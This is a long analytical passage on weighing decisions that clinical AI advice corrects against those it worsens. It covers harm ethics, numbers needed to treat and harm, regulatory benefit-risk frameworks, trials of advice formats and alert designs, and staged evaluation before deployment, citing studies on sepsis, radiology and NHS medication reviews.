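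It is disputed whether the principle of "do no harm" requires keeping AI tools out of care. *Implications of Large Language Models for Clinical Practice* argues that doctors may have a duty to do so if there is a non-negligible chance that the tools harm patients and worsen outcomes. If a risk of harm to any patient were enough, the same duty would rule out most drugs.

Sarvet and Stensrud cite the standard textbook by Beauchamp and Childress, who hold that when an action carries only a risk of harm, a doctor violates the principle by falling short of a standard of due care. If two treatments work equally well on average, she can choose either, even though some of her patients would have done better on the other. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* argues that ethical analyses often leave "harm" undefined, and the definition matters here. If harm means ending up worse off than one would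 have been, the tool exposes 200 patients to it. If it means receiving care that was a bad bet given what anyone knew at the time, perhaps none of them are harmed.

Weighting harm caused more heavily also has the awkward consequence that the right answer depends on whether the clinic already has the tool. If it does, removing the tool would worsen 800 decisions and correct 200, so a clinic that counts harm caused double should keep it. Two clinics with the same patients, evidence and values would then do opposite things indefinitely. Scauda and colleagues accept that harm is always relative to some reference policy, and *Counterfactual harm* (2022) likewise defines it against a default action. Today the natural default is the clinician's unaided decision, but that will be harder to defend once most clinicians have learned to practise with the tool.

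The rule is also hard to apply because a trial that reports just averages gives only a range for the share of worsened decisions. *What's the Harm?* (2022) shows the same for the share of patients a treatment harms. Suppose clinicians are right in 80 percent of decisions without AI and 86 percent with it. The AI could then have worsened anywhere from 0 to 14 percent of decisions. If a worsened decision counts 1.5 times as much as a corrected one, the tool's net effect per 100 decisions could be anything from a gain equal to 6 corrected decisions to a loss equal to 1.

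Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss relative to some alternative. In this example, a clinic should reject the tool if it compares each option with never using the tool, because using it could leave the clinic 1 worse off, but should accept it if it compares each option with the best it could have done, because rejecting the tool could leave it 6 worse off. When Ben-Michael and colleagues re-analysed data on an invasive heart test, their recommendations also changed substantially with the comparison, and with the weight they gave to causing a death.

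Sarvet and Stensrud object that a patient can never find out which of the four groups they were in, so nobody can check afterwards whether such a policy worked. This objection is weaker for clinical decisions than for drugs, because researchers can record a clinician's decision before and after the advice. But they still can't observe how the patient would have fared under the decision the clinician abandoned.

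*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines harm by decision support as an error by someone who would have been right alone. It studies systems that give an expert a shortlist of answers and require a choice from it. If the shortlist omits the right answer, even an expert who knows it has to choose wrongly. The paper assumes that shortening the list never turns a right choice into a wrong one as long as the right answer stays on it. Under this assumption, the harm is the share of cases that the expert gets right alone but whose right answer is missing from the list, so researchers can estimate it before anyone uses the system. Nobody can verify the assumption, and a weaker one that experiments can check gives only a range for the harm. The method doesn't apply to chatbots, because clinicians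 are free to ignore a chatbot's advice.

Straitouri and colleagues applied the method to data from two experiments and found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. If clinical tools have the same trade-off, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up so that the tools worsen fewer decisions.

### Leaving no identifiable group worse off

A third position is that a clinic may accept losses scattered unpredictably among its patients, but shouldn't use a tool on a group of patients it expects the tool to make worse off. The argument from the patient who isn't ill yet doesn't apply to someone who knows she is in such a group, because she can expect to do worse with the tool than without it.

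Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions concern children. The tool corrects 40 of these decisions (30 mild errors, 8 moderate and 2 severe) and worsens 100 (60 mild errors, 30 moderate and 10 severe).

| | Corrected | Worsened | Change in accuracy | Surplus with weights of 1, 5 and 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 decisions about children | 40 | 100 | −3 points | −340 |
| 8,000 decisions about adults | 760 | 100 | +8 points | +1,180 |
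| All 10,000 | 800 | 200 | +6 points | +840 |

If the clinic can switch the tool off for children, it should. This holds even if it only wants to maximise total health, because its surplus rises from 840 to 1,180. The two positions conflict only when the clinic can't separate the groups. This can happen because the tool must be used for everyone or no one, or because clinicians can recognise the harmed group only afterwards, as with patients who have an unusual form of a common disease. The requirement then means giving up a gain of 1,180 for adults to spare children a loss of 340, which is hard to justify unless the children's losses are much worse than the weights reflect.

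The requirement also depends on how finely one divides the patients. Suppose the tool helps everyone equally, and an evaluator splits the 10,000 decisions into 200 groups of 50. Each group can expect four corrected decisions and one worsened one, but by chance about nine groups will have more worsened than corrected. An evaluator who checks enough groups will therefore find apparent harm in some of them. Researchers can also miss a group that really is worse off. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (2023) deals with experiments in which a treatment harms one group but researchers can't see who belongs to it and must infer membership from other characteristics.

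As a compromise, Scauda and colleagues propose maximising the average gain while keeping the worst-case harm below a chosen limit. Under common conditions, the best policy is to rank groups by their gain divided by the greatest harm consistent with the data, then treat them from the top of the list down until the worst-case harm reaches the limit.

This can reverse a ranking based on average gain. In one of their examples, a treatment raises the success rate from 15 to 65 percent in one group and from 55 to 95 percent in another, so the first group gains 50 points and the second 40. But up to 15 percent of the first group could be people who would have done well without the treatment and do badly with it, compared with at most 5 percent of the second. Dividing each group's gain by this maximum share gives 3.3 for the first group and 8 for the second, which puts the second group ahead. For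 AI advice, this would favour settings in which clinicians with the tool are nearly always right, because few of their decisions can have got worse.

Software can serve everyone at once, so a clinic doesn't have to rank its patients as it would for a scarce drug. The ranking matters only if the clinic sets a limit on harm. With a limit of 100 worsened decisions per 10,000, the clinic in the example could use the tool for all its adults but none of its children. Scauda and colleagues give no formula for setting the limit, so the ethical disagreement becomes one about what the limit should be.

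### Comparing with the care actually available

All of these calculations compare the tool with a clinician who decides alone, but Wu and colleagues point out that some patients wouldn't otherwise see a suitable clinician at all.

Suppose the 10,000 decisions come from a clinic where generalists are right 86 percent of the time with the tool and wouldn't attempt these cases without it. If leaving the patients untreated would be right for 40 percent of them, the tool adds 4,600 right decisions, compared with 600 in the original example. Even if all 1,400 wrong decisions were about patients who needed no treatment, which is the worst case, the tool would correct more than four decisions for each one it worsened. A clinic that counts harm caused double would reject the tool in the original example. It would accept the tool here unless the worsened decisions were much more severe than the corrected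 ones.

This is a good argument for using an imperfect tool where patients would otherwise get no care, but it is easy to misuse. The Kenyan patients would have seen the same clinical officer without the tool, and the Nigerian health workers would normally have referred most of their patients to a physician. A clinic that compares its tool with no care at all could justify keeping a poor tool when it could have had a better one or access to a specialist by phone.

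The tool can also change what it should be compared with. If it makes leaving a doctor's post unfilled cheaper, patients who would have had a doctor end up with a less qualified clinician and a chatbot. The lack of care that seemed to justify the tool is then partly a result of it.

### Number needed to treat and to harm

Medicine has standard measures for this kind of trade-off with drugs. The *number needed to treat* is how many patients must have a treatment for one to benefit, and the *number needed to harm* is how many must have it for one to be harmed. Each is 1 divided by a difference in risk. In an example from *Concept of the Number Needed to Treat*, 15 percent of patients have an adverse event with a new therapy and 3 percent with the old one. The difference is 12 percentage points, so about one patient in eight has an adverse event because of the new therapy.

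In the 10,000 decisions, the number needed to treat is 10,000/800 = 12.5 and the number needed to harm is 10,000/200 = 50. Dividing the second by the first gives 4, which means the tool is four times as likely to help as to harm. This ratio is called the *likelihood to be helped or harmed*, and Lu, Liu and colleagues plan to use it for drugs against shingles pain (*Should we prescribe anticonvulsants for acute herpes zoster neuralgia*). For severe errors alone, the number needed to treat is 625 and the number needed to harm is 500. The ratio is then 0.8, so the tool is more likely to cause a severe error than to prevent one.

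A drug trial can usually measure both the benefit and the harm because they are different events. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) gives the example of pembrolizumab, a drug that improved survival in a lung cancer trial when added to chemotherapy. Severe adverse events occurred in 67.2 percent of patients with the drug and 65.8 percent without it. Taken at face value, that is one extra patient with a severe adverse event for every 71 treated, which researchers can weigh against the lives saved.

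The benefit and harm of AI advice are often counted in the same outcome, wrong decisions, which the advice sometimes prevents and sometimes causes. A trial then shows only the difference between the two. In the example, it would show a net gain of 6 percentage points, or one more right decision in every 17, but it would not give a number needed to harm.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports a number needed to treat of 13.9 for treatment errors at the Kenyan clinics, or about 72 fewer visits with a treatment error per 1,000. This is a net figure, so it could mean that 72 visits improved and none got worse, or that 172 improved and 100 got worse. It counts errors that reviewers found in the notes, so it doesn't show that one patient's health improved for every 14 seen.

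Drug trials have the same difficulty when a drug can cause an outcome in some patients and prevent it in others. *A Model of a Randomized Experiment* (2019) makes this point about a trial of a sepsis drug in 1,690 patients. The difference in death rates between the two groups is the share of patients the drug would kill minus the share it would save, and the trial measures only that difference.

Even when both numbers are available, they are averages. *Ten Commandments for patient-centred treatment* warns that they don't apply equally to every individual and that most patients find them hard to understand. With AI advice, the numbers depend on the clinician as well as the patient.

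### Benefit-risk frameworks

More formal methods add up benefits and harms on one scale. *Selecting patients for randomized trials* asks how many patients a clinician would be willing to treat to prevent one bad event, and calculates

net benefit = decrease in event rate − (intervention rate ÷ that number)

Suppose a clinician would consult the tool up to 50 times to avoid one wrong decision. If she consults it for every decision, the net benefit in the example is 0.06 − 1/50 = 0.04, or 4 wrong decisions avoided per 100 after allowing for the trouble of consulting it. The tool is worth using if she would consult it 17 or more times to avoid one wrong decision.

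This works well for counting the clinician's time but less well for harm, because it assumes that each use carries about the same burden. Chemotherapy is toxic whether or not the patient needed it, whereas advice that the clinician ignores only takes time to read.

*A framework for organizing and selecting quantitative approaches for benefit-harm assessment* describes another method, *net clinical benefit*, which subtracts total expected harms from total expected benefits and allows for patients' preferences. To estimate the benefit for different kinds of patient, researchers take the relative reduction in risk from trials and apply it to each patient's own risk. They assume that a drug that prevents 30 percent of strokes does so whether a patient's risk is 20 percent or 3 percent.

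Applied to AI advice, that step can predict a benefit where the tool does harm. Suppose clinicians in the 10,000-decision example were right 80 percent of the time unaided. The tool then corrected 40 percent of their wrong decisions and worsened 2.5 percent of their right ones, so their error rate fell from 20 to 14 percent, a relative reduction of 30 percent. For a specialist who is wrong in 3 percent of cases, the drug method applies the same 30 percent reduction and predicts an error rate of 2.1 percent. But if the tool corrects 40 percent of her wrong decisions and worsens 2.5 percent of her right ones, her error rate rises to 4.2 percent. The rise could be smaller if specialists are harder to mislead, but the drug method can't predict any rise because it applies the average reduction to everyone.

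Regulators rely more on structured judgement than on a single formula. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug only if its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended population when doctors use it as the label describes, according to FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). Reviewers consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how strong the evidence is and how far the remaining risks can be managed. US law on medical devices similarly requires weighing probable benefit against probable risk.

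This approach draws on several of the ethical positions. The FDA starts with a drug's total effect on the population. It accepts more risk when patients have no other treatment and less when the drug is for healthy people. If the benefits outweigh the risks only for some patients, the FDA can approve the drug for them alone, much as the clinic in the example could switch the tool off for children. In its guidance, the agency acknowledges that this approach can conflict with individual choices, since it may reject a drug that some patients would choose to take.

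A chatbot fits this scheme badly, partly because it has no single intended use. The same program can suggest an antibiotic, interpret a blood test and advise on whether to send someone home, each with its own balance of corrected and worsened decisions. Its effect also depends on how clinicians respond to it, whereas a drug's effect doesn't depend on whether the doctor believes in it. At the Kenyan clinics, the tool had no clear effect on treatment errors until managers coached clinicians to act on its alerts.

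The FDA also looks more favourably on a risky drug if patients can tell early whether it is working, because those who don't benefit can stop. Clinicians seldom get that kind of feedback on advice. The patient with a clot in her lung may go to another hospital, and the doctor who cancelled her scan on the chatbot's advice may never learn that the scan was needed.

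## Which designs reduce the losses without giving up the gains?

A clinic can reduce worsened decisions by getting clinicians to use the AI less, but this also reduces corrected ones. In the example with 800 corrected and 200 worsened decisions, a warning that made clinicians ignore half of all advice would leave 400 corrected and 100 worsened, cutting the net gain from 600 to 300. A useful safeguard has to make clinicians more selective about which advice they follow. If it prevents 100 of the 200 worsened decisions, accuracy rises only if it also prevents fewer than 100 of the 800 corrections. For a clinic that counts each worsened decision twice as heavily as a corrected one, that limit rises to 200.

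In the planted-error trial, flawed advice lowered clinicians' scores even after 20 hours of training. The training may still have made them more selective about which advice they followed, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Other designs change how the advice looks, when it appears or which advice clinicians see.

### An AI that was weakest on complex cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall too low to supply the organs. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. Too much fluid can build up in the lungs, so the right combination is often unclear.

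Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested an AI that recommends a combination of fluids and vasopressors for the next four hours. The AI, which is not a language model, searches intensive care records for the 100 most similar cases, calculates their hospital death rate under each of 12 treatments and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate. A low death rate doesn't prove that a treatment works, because it may reflect which patients received it. In the paper's sample screen, for example, the AI recommends stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all vasopressors, which doctors tend to do when a patient is already recovering.

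The researchers first compared the model's recommendations with what doctors had done for 6,928 patients whose records it hadn't trained on. They estimated the results of following the model by giving more weight to patients whose doctors had made the choices it would have made. Survival scored 15 points and death minus 15, with small adjustments for changes in how ill the patient was. The model's estimated score was 2.97 points higher than the doctors'.

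If that difference came entirely from survival, it would mean about ten more survivors per 100 patients. That is implausibly large for software that matched the doctors' decisions 68 percent of the time on fluids and 91 percent of the time on vasopressors, so the estimate is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

| Patients | Share of patients | Model's score minus doctors' | Difference from the model's advantage in other patients |
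|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) | |
| Plausible treatments very different from one another | 40% | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83 (−8.11 to −1.29) |
| Abnormal results in at least five of eight groups of tests | 21% | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00 (−9.73 to −1.42) |
| At least four plausible treatments | 16% | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78 (−8.56 to 0.82) |
| Severe illness | 26% | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14 (−4.26 to 3.19) |

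The brackets give 95 percent intervals. The model did significantly worse in two kinds of complex case than in other cases, but not significantly worse than the doctors in any group. Severe illness alone made little difference. The model's average advantage therefore doesn't show that it was weaker in the cases where doctors are most likely to want help.

### How physicians improved on poor advice

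Sivaraman and colleagues then gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex written cases each, based on real patients. The physicians chose from 14 to 16 treatments per case and saw the AI's advice on all but one case. Some physicians saw a single recommended treatment, others saw two or three options to consider, and the rest saw one to three options to avoid. Five specialists had already rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). A choice counted as optimal only if it had the highest rating for that patient.

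| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons), and it did significantly better than showing options to avoid. The 31.8 percent implies that the AI recommended an optimal treatment in only about two of the six cases. Physicians who saw that recommendation still did much better than they would have by copying it.

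The physicians managed this partly by adapting the advice. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and called a treatment adjacent if it was one step from the recommended one. When the recommendation was poor, the share of physicians choosing an adjacent treatment rose from 26 percent without advice to 39 percent with it. When the recommendation was good, the share fell from 49 to 21 percent. The first change could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes was highly significant. When the recommendation was poor, adjacent treatments were optimal far more often than treatments further away.

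One case is a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53. She needs her pressure raised, but she is slightly breathless and has faint crackles in her lungs, which may mean excess fluid. Physicians who saw a recommended treatment were 24 percentage points more likely than unaided physicians to choose a plan that made the vasopressor depend on how she responded to fluid. The AI couldn't have recommended that plan, because none of the 12 treatments it could choose from was conditional.

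Sivaraman and colleagues think that disagreeing with a recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient. Physicians who saw a single recommendation were more likely to report that the AI had made them second-guess their plan. But only seven participants wrote that it had made them think harder about the case, and the researchers decided to analyze adaptation only after collecting the data.

Adapting the advice worked here because the best treatments tended to lie close to the AI's poor recommendations. If the advice had been far off, moving partway towards it could have made a good plan worse, as it did for the pathologist whose correct estimate of 20 percent became 29. Physicians were also 19 percentage points more likely to choose exactly what the AI recommended, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Some of these physicians probably gave up a better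 plan, though we can't tell from the experiment how many.

Less experienced doctors may not adapt advice as well as the physicians in this experiment did. Of those physicians, 78 percent rated themselves experts in treating sepsis, and most worked at university hospitals.

### Is less directive advice safer?

Sivaraman and colleagues expected the two lists to protect physicians from poor advice by leaving them the final choice, but the lists seem to have had the opposite effect. When all the options to consider were poor, the share of physicians choosing one of them rose from 2 percent without advice to 18 percent with it. When the AI warned against a good treatment, the share choosing that treatment fell from 16 to 4 percent.

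A list of options gives a physician more to interpret, which may leave less attention for the patient. Some physicians were frustrated when the AI offered conflicting options with similar confidence, and 23 of those shown options to avoid would have preferred to know what to do. A list can also make a bad option seem acceptable by putting it alongside reasonable ones.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found something similar with a language model. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

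| Format of the advice | Gain over no AI | How often GPT-4 was right |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% |

The list contained the right answer as often as the step-by-step advice did, but it helped radiologists much less. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of the study for healthcare managers, the list also made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

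The comparison puts the list at some disadvantage, because its first suggestion was wrong more often than the diagnosis in either other format. The step-by-step advice was also right for one more patient in every 20 than the unexplained diagnosis, which could account for some of its advantage. An explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing, as it did for lay people judging photographs of moles. A clinic choosing a format for safety would first need to know how well clinicians perform with each one when the advice is wrong.

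Another option is to show clinicians the relevant facts without a recommendation. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested this with 35 doctors and other clinicians deciding whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A simulated AI summarised the patient's information, either alone or with a recommendation that was occasionally wrong. Participants made significantly more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation than with no AI. The summary alone didn't significantly improve decisions, but its results also didn't differ significantly from those with the recommendation added, so a larger study might find that the summary alone helps.

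The results show that giving clinicians more freedom to choose doesn't reliably protect them from poor advice. A single recommendation may not always be best, though, since its advantage over the options to consider in the sepsis experiment could be due to chance.

### Who should give an opinion first?

If clinicians anchor on the first opinion they see, they should form their own before reading the AI's. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* supports this. In its experiment, physicians who received advice after making an initial diagnosis were more accurate than those who received it along with the patient's information, and both groups did better than physicians without AI. Those who diagnosed first were also better at telling right advice from wrong and gained more from good advice that contradicted them. However, the physicians had to think aloud, which may have made them more reflective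 than they would be in a clinic.

Mastrianni and colleagues review other studies, some of them outside medicine, in which delaying the advice or asking for a provisional decision made people less likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. These designs would prevent some of the errors that AI advice causes, but also some of the corrections. With a tool that is usually right, they could easily prevent more corrections than errors.

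Time pressure may make this worse. In one experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues describe, people who saw the AI's prediction first were less likely to move away from a wrong one when time was short. In another, people who had already decided were less likely to switch to the AI's answer under time pressure. In both cases, people in a hurry seem to have stuck with whichever opinion came first. The participants weren't experts in the tasks, but if clinicians behave the same way, those who decide before seeing the AI's advice would be more likely to keep their decision when hurried, whether or not it was correct.

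A clinician who has committed to a plan may also resent being contradicted. *The Devil's Advocate*, an article about an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors, argues that delayed advice can feel like a threat to professional identity, especially for senior experts.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 American physicians the same written cases used in the American trial of 50 physicians, along with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. In one group, the AI analysed each case before the physician answered. In the other, the physician answered first using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the chat. The AI gave its own analysis, then set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

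Physicians averaged 85 percent when the AI answered first and 82 percent when they answered first. Before seeing any advice, the second group averaged 75 percent. The AI alone averaged 87 percent. The gap of about 3 points between the two orders could be due to chance, because the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points.

The AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable. But GPT-4 was right so often on these cases that anything that made physicians follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores, so the result doesn't show that physicians judge advice better when they see it first. A trial with more wrong advice might favour the other order.

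Because the other group answered before and after the advice, Everett and colleagues could count changes in both directions. On a scale of 0 to 4 for the diagnosis and next steps, the score rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, but the paper reports 146 cases.) The increases totaled 102 points and the decreases totaled 13.

The score fell in about 8 percent of cases, compared with about 3 percent of decisions in the studies of ear photographs, endoscopy videos and guideline scenarios. But 11 of the 12 falls were by one point, which might mean a vaguer diagnosis or a less useful next step rather than a wrong decision. No group revised its answers without AI, so the advice may not have caused some of the rises and falls.

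Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the improvement, since GPT-4 had barely helped physicians in the earlier trial. This is plausible but unproven, because no group in the new trial used an ordinary chatbot. The new trial's physicians were also more familiar with generative AI. Only 8 percent had never used it, compared with 32 percent in the earlier trial.

The trial also revealed a problem with letting the physician go first. The researchers told the AI to disregard the physician's three initial diagnoses, but in a sample of 58 cases, all three appeared in the AI's own list 48 percent of the time when the AI was given them and 3 percent of the time when it wasn't. Lopez and colleagues also found that such an instruction doesn't make the second opinion independent.

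Software could avoid this by keeping the two opinions separate. The physician would enter the facts of the case and a plan, but the model would receive only the facts. The physician would see the model's answer after committing to the plan, and a further step could then compare the two. This would prevent either answer from anchoring the other, except where the physician's hunch had influenced which facts they entered. It would also keep a record of the physician's plan from before they saw the advice. Everett and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, and it would take longer. In their trial, physicians who followed the instructions spent about a minute and a half more per case when they answered first.

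### Telling clinicians when to be suspicious

A clinician who knew which advice was likely to be wrong could question it without doubting the rest. The Pakistani group behind the planted-error trial tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional advice from GPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors for three of the cases. Half the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw the model's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light with a confidence rating for each case.

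According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light is red if the average rating is below the model's usual accuracy and orange if it is higher. It is green only if all three ratings are 100 percent.

Physicians who saw the prompts scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9). According to Syfrah (2026), a website that tracks trials, most of the marks depend on the top diagnosis, as in the planted-error trial, so the result is weaker evidence about tests and treatment. The same physicians saw both the statement of accuracy and the coloured light, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

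The 7.6 points are also an average over cases with flawed advice and cases with sound advice, so they don't show whether the physicians kept accepting correct advice. The physicians may have scored about 15 points higher when the advice was flawed and the same when it was sound, or 25 points higher when it was flawed and 10 points lower when it was sound, because the prompts made them doubt good advice too.

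This would matter a lot in a clinic, where much less than half of the advice is wrong. Suppose the error rate is 5 percent and clinicians respond as they did in the trial. The prompts would raise the average score by about 0.8 points in the first scenario and lower it by about 8 in the second. Given the trial's average result, the prompts would do net harm at that error rate if they lowered scores on sound advice by more than about 0.8 points. They might instead have raised those scores by reassuring physicians about the advice, in which case the benefit in a clinic would be larger.

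A clinic could produce the same kind of signal, since it comes from other language models and doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but it would probably work less well. The researchers had altered the flawed recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice it might never have given. It is likely to be more confident in its own mistakes, and the other two models may share some of them. If a doctor leaves an important symptom out of the notes, all three could confidently agree on the wrong diagnosis. A rating of the diagnosis might also miss omissions from the plan, such as a necessary test.

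Red lights would also be less trustworthy when the AI is rarely wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 80 percent of wrong advice and 10 percent of right advice. If half the advice is wrong, as in the trial, 89 percent of red lights mark wrong advice. If 5 percent is wrong, only 30 percent do, and clinicians may learn to ignore red lights.

### Alerts only when the software finds a likely error

Software can also show advice only when it finds a probable mistake in the clinician's plan. Everett and colleagues drew on earlier work in which AI critiques doctors' plans rather than offering its own. Clinicians with a sound plan would usually see no advice, so they would have less reason to abandon it.

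The alerts at Penda's clinics come close to this design, but researchers compared them with no tool, not with advice shown every time. It is therefore still unknown whether alerts worsen fewer decisions than constant advice, and how many corrections they miss.

Which designs work best probably depends on who receives the alerts. Suppose the software raises an alert for 70 percent of wrong plans and 5 percent of right ones, and clinicians act on half of the alerts. Each time they act, they correct a wrong plan or spoil a right one.

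| In 1,000 decisions | Clinician right 80% of the time | Clinician right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for wrong plans | 140 | 35 |
| Alerts for right plans | 40 | about 48 |
| Corrected decisions | 70 | about 18 |
| Worsened decisions | 20 | about 24 |

The same alert helps the first clinician and slightly harms the second. Experts may be better at dismissing false alarms, but if they aren't, they need a stricter threshold. If only 2 percent of right plans triggered an alert, the second clinician's worsened decisions would fall from about 24 to 10. A stricter threshold would usually catch fewer wrong plans too, so a hospital would have to measure both effects at each setting.

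The absence of an alert can also do harm if clinicians take it as approval. Alerts don't help when the software agrees with a wrong plan, as the Kenyan tool sometimes did. Software that worked out its own plan from the patient's details before reading the clinician's might catch more of these mistakes.

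## What should be required before and after deployment?

A hospital can allow an AI tool, allow it only for some tasks or users, run it silently (so that clinicians don't see its advice) or withhold it. The hospital should decide separately for each task, because a tool can be reliable at one task and dangerous at another.

The evidence can be gathered in four stages. If a tool fails the first stage, reviewers have lost some time but no patient has been put at risk.

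| Stage | What it can detect | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Silent test on local records | How often the advice is wrong, and for which tasks and patients | How clinicians respond to the advice |
| Supervised pilot that records the plan before and after advice | Corrected and worsened decisions | Rare injuries, and habits that form once supervision ends |
| Comparative trial | The net effect on patients, and side effects such as longer waits | Which decisions got worse, and harm too rare for a trial of its size |
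| Monitoring with stopping rules | Changes after a software update, and some rare injuries | Injuries that nobody connects with the advice |

### Testing on real records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on patient records from Cheshire and Merseyside, a region of England's National Health Service (NHS). The model had to review each patient's medication, list any problems and propose a specific action. The researchers could run the model, released in August 2025, inside the secure system that held the records.

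They picked 300 patients from a test set of 200,000. A hundred had at least one recognised warning sign of unsafe prescribing, and a hundred were similar patients with none. The last hundred also had none, but the model had flagged half of them. An experienced clinician who hadn't helped build the system then assessed its output for the 277 patients with usable data.

| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Needed a change, according to the reviewer | 206 |
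| Model flagged a problem | 206 |
| Model also identified every problem correctly | 121 |
| Model also proposed the right action | 71 |
| Needed no change, according to the reviewer | 71 |
| Model correctly flagged nothing | 59 |

The model identified all 206 patients who needed a change, but it was completely right about only 71 of them (34 percent). Normand and colleagues report a higher figure, 46.9 percent, which includes the 59 patients who needed no change. Neither figure applies to ordinary patients, because a third of the original sample had warning signs, compared with about 4 percent of the 200,000.

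The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five types.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on too little information | 51 | Advised withholding methotrexate because of a drug interaction, without consulting a specialist about the risk of a serious relapse |
| Applying a guideline that didn't suit the patient | 49 | Advised a frail 80-year-old woman to restart all the heart drugs she had stopped nine months earlier |
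| Misunderstanding how the NHS works | 30 | Mistook two strengths of ramipril for a duplicate, although a dose of 3.75 mg takes two tablets |
| Getting facts wrong | 25 | Described Monomil XL, a heart drug, as an opioid |
| Taking an unsafe route to the right goal | 23 | Advised a woman to stop her contraceptive pill before discussing an alternative |

Only 14 percent of the failures were factual errors, so giving the model a drug reference would not fix most of them. Better instructions may not be enough either. The researchers had already told the model that doctors often combine two prescriptions to reach a dose, and had instructed it to consider whether a patient was near the end of life, but it still made both kinds of mistake.

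The instructions may have encouraged some failures. They required decisive action, as Normand and colleagues acknowledge, and included "Stop verapamil immediately" as an example of a good recommendation. The only failure the researchers classed as potentially severe was advice to stop verapamil immediately for a patient who needed it to control their heart rate.

If clinicians had followed the faulty advice without checking it, about 48 percent of the failures would have caused no harm, 44 percent mild harm and 7.5 percent moderate harm. Normand and colleagues warn that medication reviews may offer fewer chances for a catastrophic mistake than emergency care does.

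A hospital that copies this design has to decide what counts as the right answer, and it can't rely only on what doctors did next. In these records, 30.8 percent of patients had their medication changed within three months of a review that found a problem, compared with 30.2 percent after a review that found none.

An expert reviewer is a better standard, but this one read the model's output before giving an opinion. To estimate how much that mattered, the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient. For patients where it had first flagged nothing, it flagged a problem in 37 percent of the repeat runs. They calculate that a model this inconsistent should have agreed with the reviewer on at most 88 percent of patients, but the output the reviewer saw agreed on 95.7 percent. They attribute the roughly 8-point difference to anchoring, which means the advice had probably swayed the clinician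 judging it. Hospitals can avoid this by having reviewers write their own plans before seeing the model's.

The reviewer and the model also saw only coded entries, so some of the missing context may have been in free-text notes that a working doctor would have read. The model is now old. A hospital should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, rather than assume the new version is better. A smaller version of the same model scored much lower on these patients, and letting the larger one reason for longer didn't raise its score.

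### A tool that can suggest tests but not doses

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that reads a patient's record, points out tests the clinician has missed and recommends changes to drug doses. The hospital runs the tool on 1,000 records without showing its suggestions to the treating clinicians. Reviewers write their own plans first, then grade the tool's suggestions.

| | Missed tests | Dose changes |
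|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 210 | 90 |
| Unnecessary, with little potential for harm | 87 | 42 |
| Potentially harmful | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 300 | 150 |

One percent of the suggested tests are potentially harmful, compared with 12 percent of the dose changes. The hospital pilots the test suggestions and keeps the dose advice hidden. It could later show the dose advice to pharmacists alone, but would need a separate pilot to find out whether they catch the 18 dangerous changes.

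In the pilot, clinicians write a full plan for each of 400 patients. They then see the tool's suggestions for a randomly chosen half of the patients and reconsider their plans without suggestions for the other half. A senior colleague checks every final plan before anyone acts on it.

| | Saw suggestions (200) | Only reconsidered (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected plans | 40 | 10 |
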